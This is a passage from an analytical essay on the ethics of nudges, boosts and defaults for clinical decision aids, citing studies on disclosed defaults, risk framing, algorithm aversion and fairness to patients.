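Boosts take time from the people they are meant to help. A two-hour course for 300 clinicians uses 600 hours they could have spent with patients, while a default takes almost none of their time. The course may also fail. Hertwig cites Willis, who argued in 2011 that financial education has had limited success at best.

Boosts also favor people who find learning easy. In Caballero and Ploner's energy experiment, the decision tree did not help lower-income participants, who did better with the default. If a hospital relies on training alone, patients whose doctors learned little from it will get worse decisions, and patients usually can't tell which doctors those are. Fairness is therefore sometimes a reason to use a default, or at least to provide one for people who haven't finished the training.

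How a designer presents evidence can change what people decide. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a study of a cancer test that would lower a person's chance of dying from the disease over ten years from about 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. 80% of people said they would probably take the test when they read that it cut the risk "by around one third", compared with 53% when they read the two absolute figures. Supporters of boosts therefore prefer absolute figures, but someone still has to choose which ones to show.

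Bovens gives an example in which fuller information might lead to more deaths. An infographic on breast cancer screening shows that of 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three with it, but screening leads another three to have treatment they never needed. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the graphic, although its leaflet gives similar figures in words. Bovens wonders whether the NHS feared that women would refuse screening, which it estimates saves 1,300 lives a year. He suggests that health authorities may sometimes want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

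Hertwig and colleagues respond that the infographic left out false positives and the distress they cause. They don't think officials or a medical industry with its own interests should make this trade-off for women.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, people who saw a model's real results became less willing to use it, even though its forecasts were more accurate than a person's. A hospital could keep more doctors using a decision aid by hiding its mistakes, but it would be more honest, and probably safer, to show the aid's full record next to the doctors' own. Doctors make many decisions with an aid and will eventually see its mistakes for themselves. If the hospital had hidden them, doctors would then have a reason to distrust the hospital's figures as well as the aid.

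Boosts can also shift responsibility from institutions to individuals. Bovens summarizes a 2023 argument by Chater and Loewenstein, who distinguish policies that try to change individuals (the "i-frame") from policies that change the system they live in (the "s-frame"). They think i-frame policies have modest effects and crowd out bigger reforms, because politicians and businesses prefer to leave problems to individuals. The same criticism can be made of nudges.

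Hertwig and colleagues answer that boosts were always meant to be used alongside laws and taxes, not to replace them. But this doesn't show that companies and governments will use those other tools. The maker of an aid that fails on blurred scans might offer a course on spotting those failures because this is cheaper than fixing the aid. An employer might offer training in statistics to staff who override the aid only because they fear looking dispensable. In both cases, someone other than the people taking the course would have to solve the problem.

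### Do defaults still work when people know about them?

If defaults worked only in secret, they would break Hertwig's third rule. Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with 758 people, who filled in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care. The form's preselected answers favored comfort for some people and prolonging life for others. Half learned about the preselected answers before filling in the form and half only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing preselected.

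The table gives the share who chose comfort over life-prolonging treatment, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes:

| | Comfort preselected | Prolonging life preselected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form with no default, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

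Telling people about the default beforehand appeared to weaken its effect but not eliminate it. Among those people, the effect was statistically significant for the average across treatments and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments. The participants were highly educated, and their answers had no real consequences. Most had a firm general preference for comfort, which the defaults did not change.

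Participants learned from the notice that others had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to read theirs as a recommendation. The default still influenced them, which means defaults can't work only by giving advice. This supports the critics' view that part of the effect bypasses judgment.

The notice did not explain why defaults influence people. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of explanation in a laboratory, using a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. The default raised contributions, and telling people about its possible influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that transparency, if anything, increased nudges' effect on behavior. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen,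 2024) criticizes the methods used in this research, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than the general finding that defaults work without secrecy.

Loewenstein and colleagues think the result supports the ethical case for defaults, but it could also weaken that case. People may keep a disclosed default because they approve of it or because they can't escape its influence. On the second form, nothing was preselected and the participants knew what had happened, yet their answers still differed by 11 points. Telling users they can always change the answer is less reassuring if the first answer has already affected how they think.

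Asking people whether they want a nudge is one way to tell whether they approve of it or are helpless to resist it. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) found that nudges still worked on people who had not consented to them, but left them worse off. Showing doctors a notice on the screen therefore doesn't replace asking them whether they want the default.

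### Three questions for a decision aid

Calling an intervention a nudge or a boost doesn't settle whether it is legitimate, so a hospital could ask three questions about it. Would it still work if users were told about it? Can users easily resist it? Would its effect shrink if the aid became less accurate? The answers are quite different for a recommendation that is accepted by default and a track record that is selectively chosen.

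**Disclosure.** A department that pre-accepts the aid's recommendations can add a note saying that it does so because doctors were using the aid too little. Judging by the experiments, a pre-accepted recommendation with this note would probably keep much of its effect. The slogan that an aid "caught 42 errors this quarter" can't carry an honest note, because the note would have to mention the 18 disagreements in which the doctors were right. Doctors might still defer, since 42 out of 60 is a good record, but they would be doing so because of the full record instead of the slogan.

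A doctor with a firm view can resist a filled-in answer by changing it with one click, if the designer has made it that simple. Resisting is harder for a doctor who is tired or hasn't formed a view. The slogan leaves a doctor free to ignore the aid, but she can't allow for cases she has never heard of.

A default steers people just as strongly after an aid becomes less accurate, unless someone is monitoring it. The slogan would become slightly less impressive. If the aid in the 70/80 example falls to 60% accuracy, the advertised number, which counts cases where the aid is right and the person is wrong, drops from 24 to 18 in every 100, while the unadvertised number of cases where the aid is wrong and the person is right doubles from 14 to 28. A designer who can choose which three months of results to advertise may avoid even that small drop.

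The table adds two other interventions for comparison:

| | Survives disclosure? | Easy to resist? | Weaker if the aid gets worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-accepted recommendation | Probably, in part | Yes, given time and one click | No, unless someone monitors it |
| Selective track record | No | No, because users can't see what is missing | Slightly |
| Arguments an algorithm picks to steer users toward the better answer | Unknown | Not easily, for the same reason | Yes, if the algorithm detects the change |
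| Complete, recent record by type of case | Yes | Yes | Yes, after enough new cases |

The answers conflict most clearly between the default and the algorithm in *From Text to Trust*. The default is open and easy to refuse, but it doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. The algorithm takes the quality of the advice into account but hides opposing arguments.

Disclosure should come first, because doctors and outside reviewers can't check an intervention they don't know exists. That rules out the selective track record, and it means the algorithm should let users see the arguments it left out. But disclosure isn't enough, because a default that pushes doctors toward wrong answers harms patients even if it is announced. A hospital that can't monitor an aid's accuracy therefore shouldn't pre-accept its recommendations.

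Improving an approach in one respect can make it worse in another. A note saying "the hospital recommends this answer" is honest, but a doctor who fears blame may find the answer harder to reject. Asking doctors for a reason before each override helps the hospital discover where the aid fails, but it also makes overriding more work.

### Urgent decisions

Nudges seem better suited to emergencies, because a doctor with two minutes can't study a decision aid's track record. But she also has less chance to resist a default. Hertwig similarly argues that when people have little attention or motivation, a default may be the only thing that works, but they may also keep it when it is wrong.

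People can learn some skills before an emergency. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a survey in nine European countries about what to do when someone has a heart attack or stroke. Calling an ambulance at once was the most common answer in only three of them. Teaching people the main symptoms and this one response is a boost they can use in an emergency. Designers can also make a skill quick to use. Doctors often screen for depressed mood with a 21-item questionnaire, but in one study a decision tree of at most four yes-or-no questions detected it as well as two more complicated methods did.

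Where the hospital does use a default, it should consider the harm done by each kind of mistake as well as accuracy. Suppose failing to treat sepsis does five times as much harm as treating a patient who doesn't have it. If *p* is the chance of sepsis, treatment is the better choice when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one sixth. Treatment could then be a sensible default even if most of the aid's alarms were false. The doctors can debate the five-to-one figure and agree to the default while they have time to think, and review the overrides afterwards.

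### When someone else pays for the mistake

Most arguments about nudges concern people whose choices mainly affect themselves. Hertwig mentions that organ donation affects third parties but deliberately sets this aside. With professional decision aids, third parties usually matter most, such as the patient who suffers when a radiologist rejects good advice.

The complaint about paternalism is weaker when a hospital nudges a radiologist for her patients' sake, because the hospital isn't treating her as someone who can't look after her own interests. She has no right to miss fractures she could have found with help. If the evidence is strong enough, the hospital may even require her to consult the aid, which goes further than a nudge.

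She still has a legitimate claim to use what she knows. When she overrules the aid because she has noticed something it missed, the patient benefits. And if she is legally responsible for the report, it would be unfair to make disagreeing with the aid so difficult that the decision is hers only in name.

Sunstein's test also needs adjusting, because the patient, rather than the doctor, should judge whether the nudge was beneficial. Doctors' interests can differ from their patients'. Hertwig describes defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests or procedures because they fear a lawsuit. Similarly, a doctor might accept a recorded recommendation she thinks is wrong because overriding it would look bad in court, and a default would make accepting it easier.

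Patients can't override a default on their doctor's screen and usually don't know it is there. Loan applicants are in the same position when the officer's form opens with "refuse" already selected. A notice to the officer doesn't help the applicant, who needs to know that a decision aid was involved and how to get a person to look at the case again.

A default can also raise average accuracy while making diagnoses less accurate for some patients. In the earlier record of 60 disagreements, suppose the radiologist had been keeping all her own answers and a default led her to accept all of the aid's. She would get 31 more clear scans right and 7 more poor-quality scans wrong. Overall, 24 more patients would get the right diagnosis, but those with poor-quality scans would be misdiagnosed more often, and they might mostly come from a clinic with old equipment. If those figures held up in a larger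 sample, the hospital could justify the default for clear scans but not for poor-quality ones.
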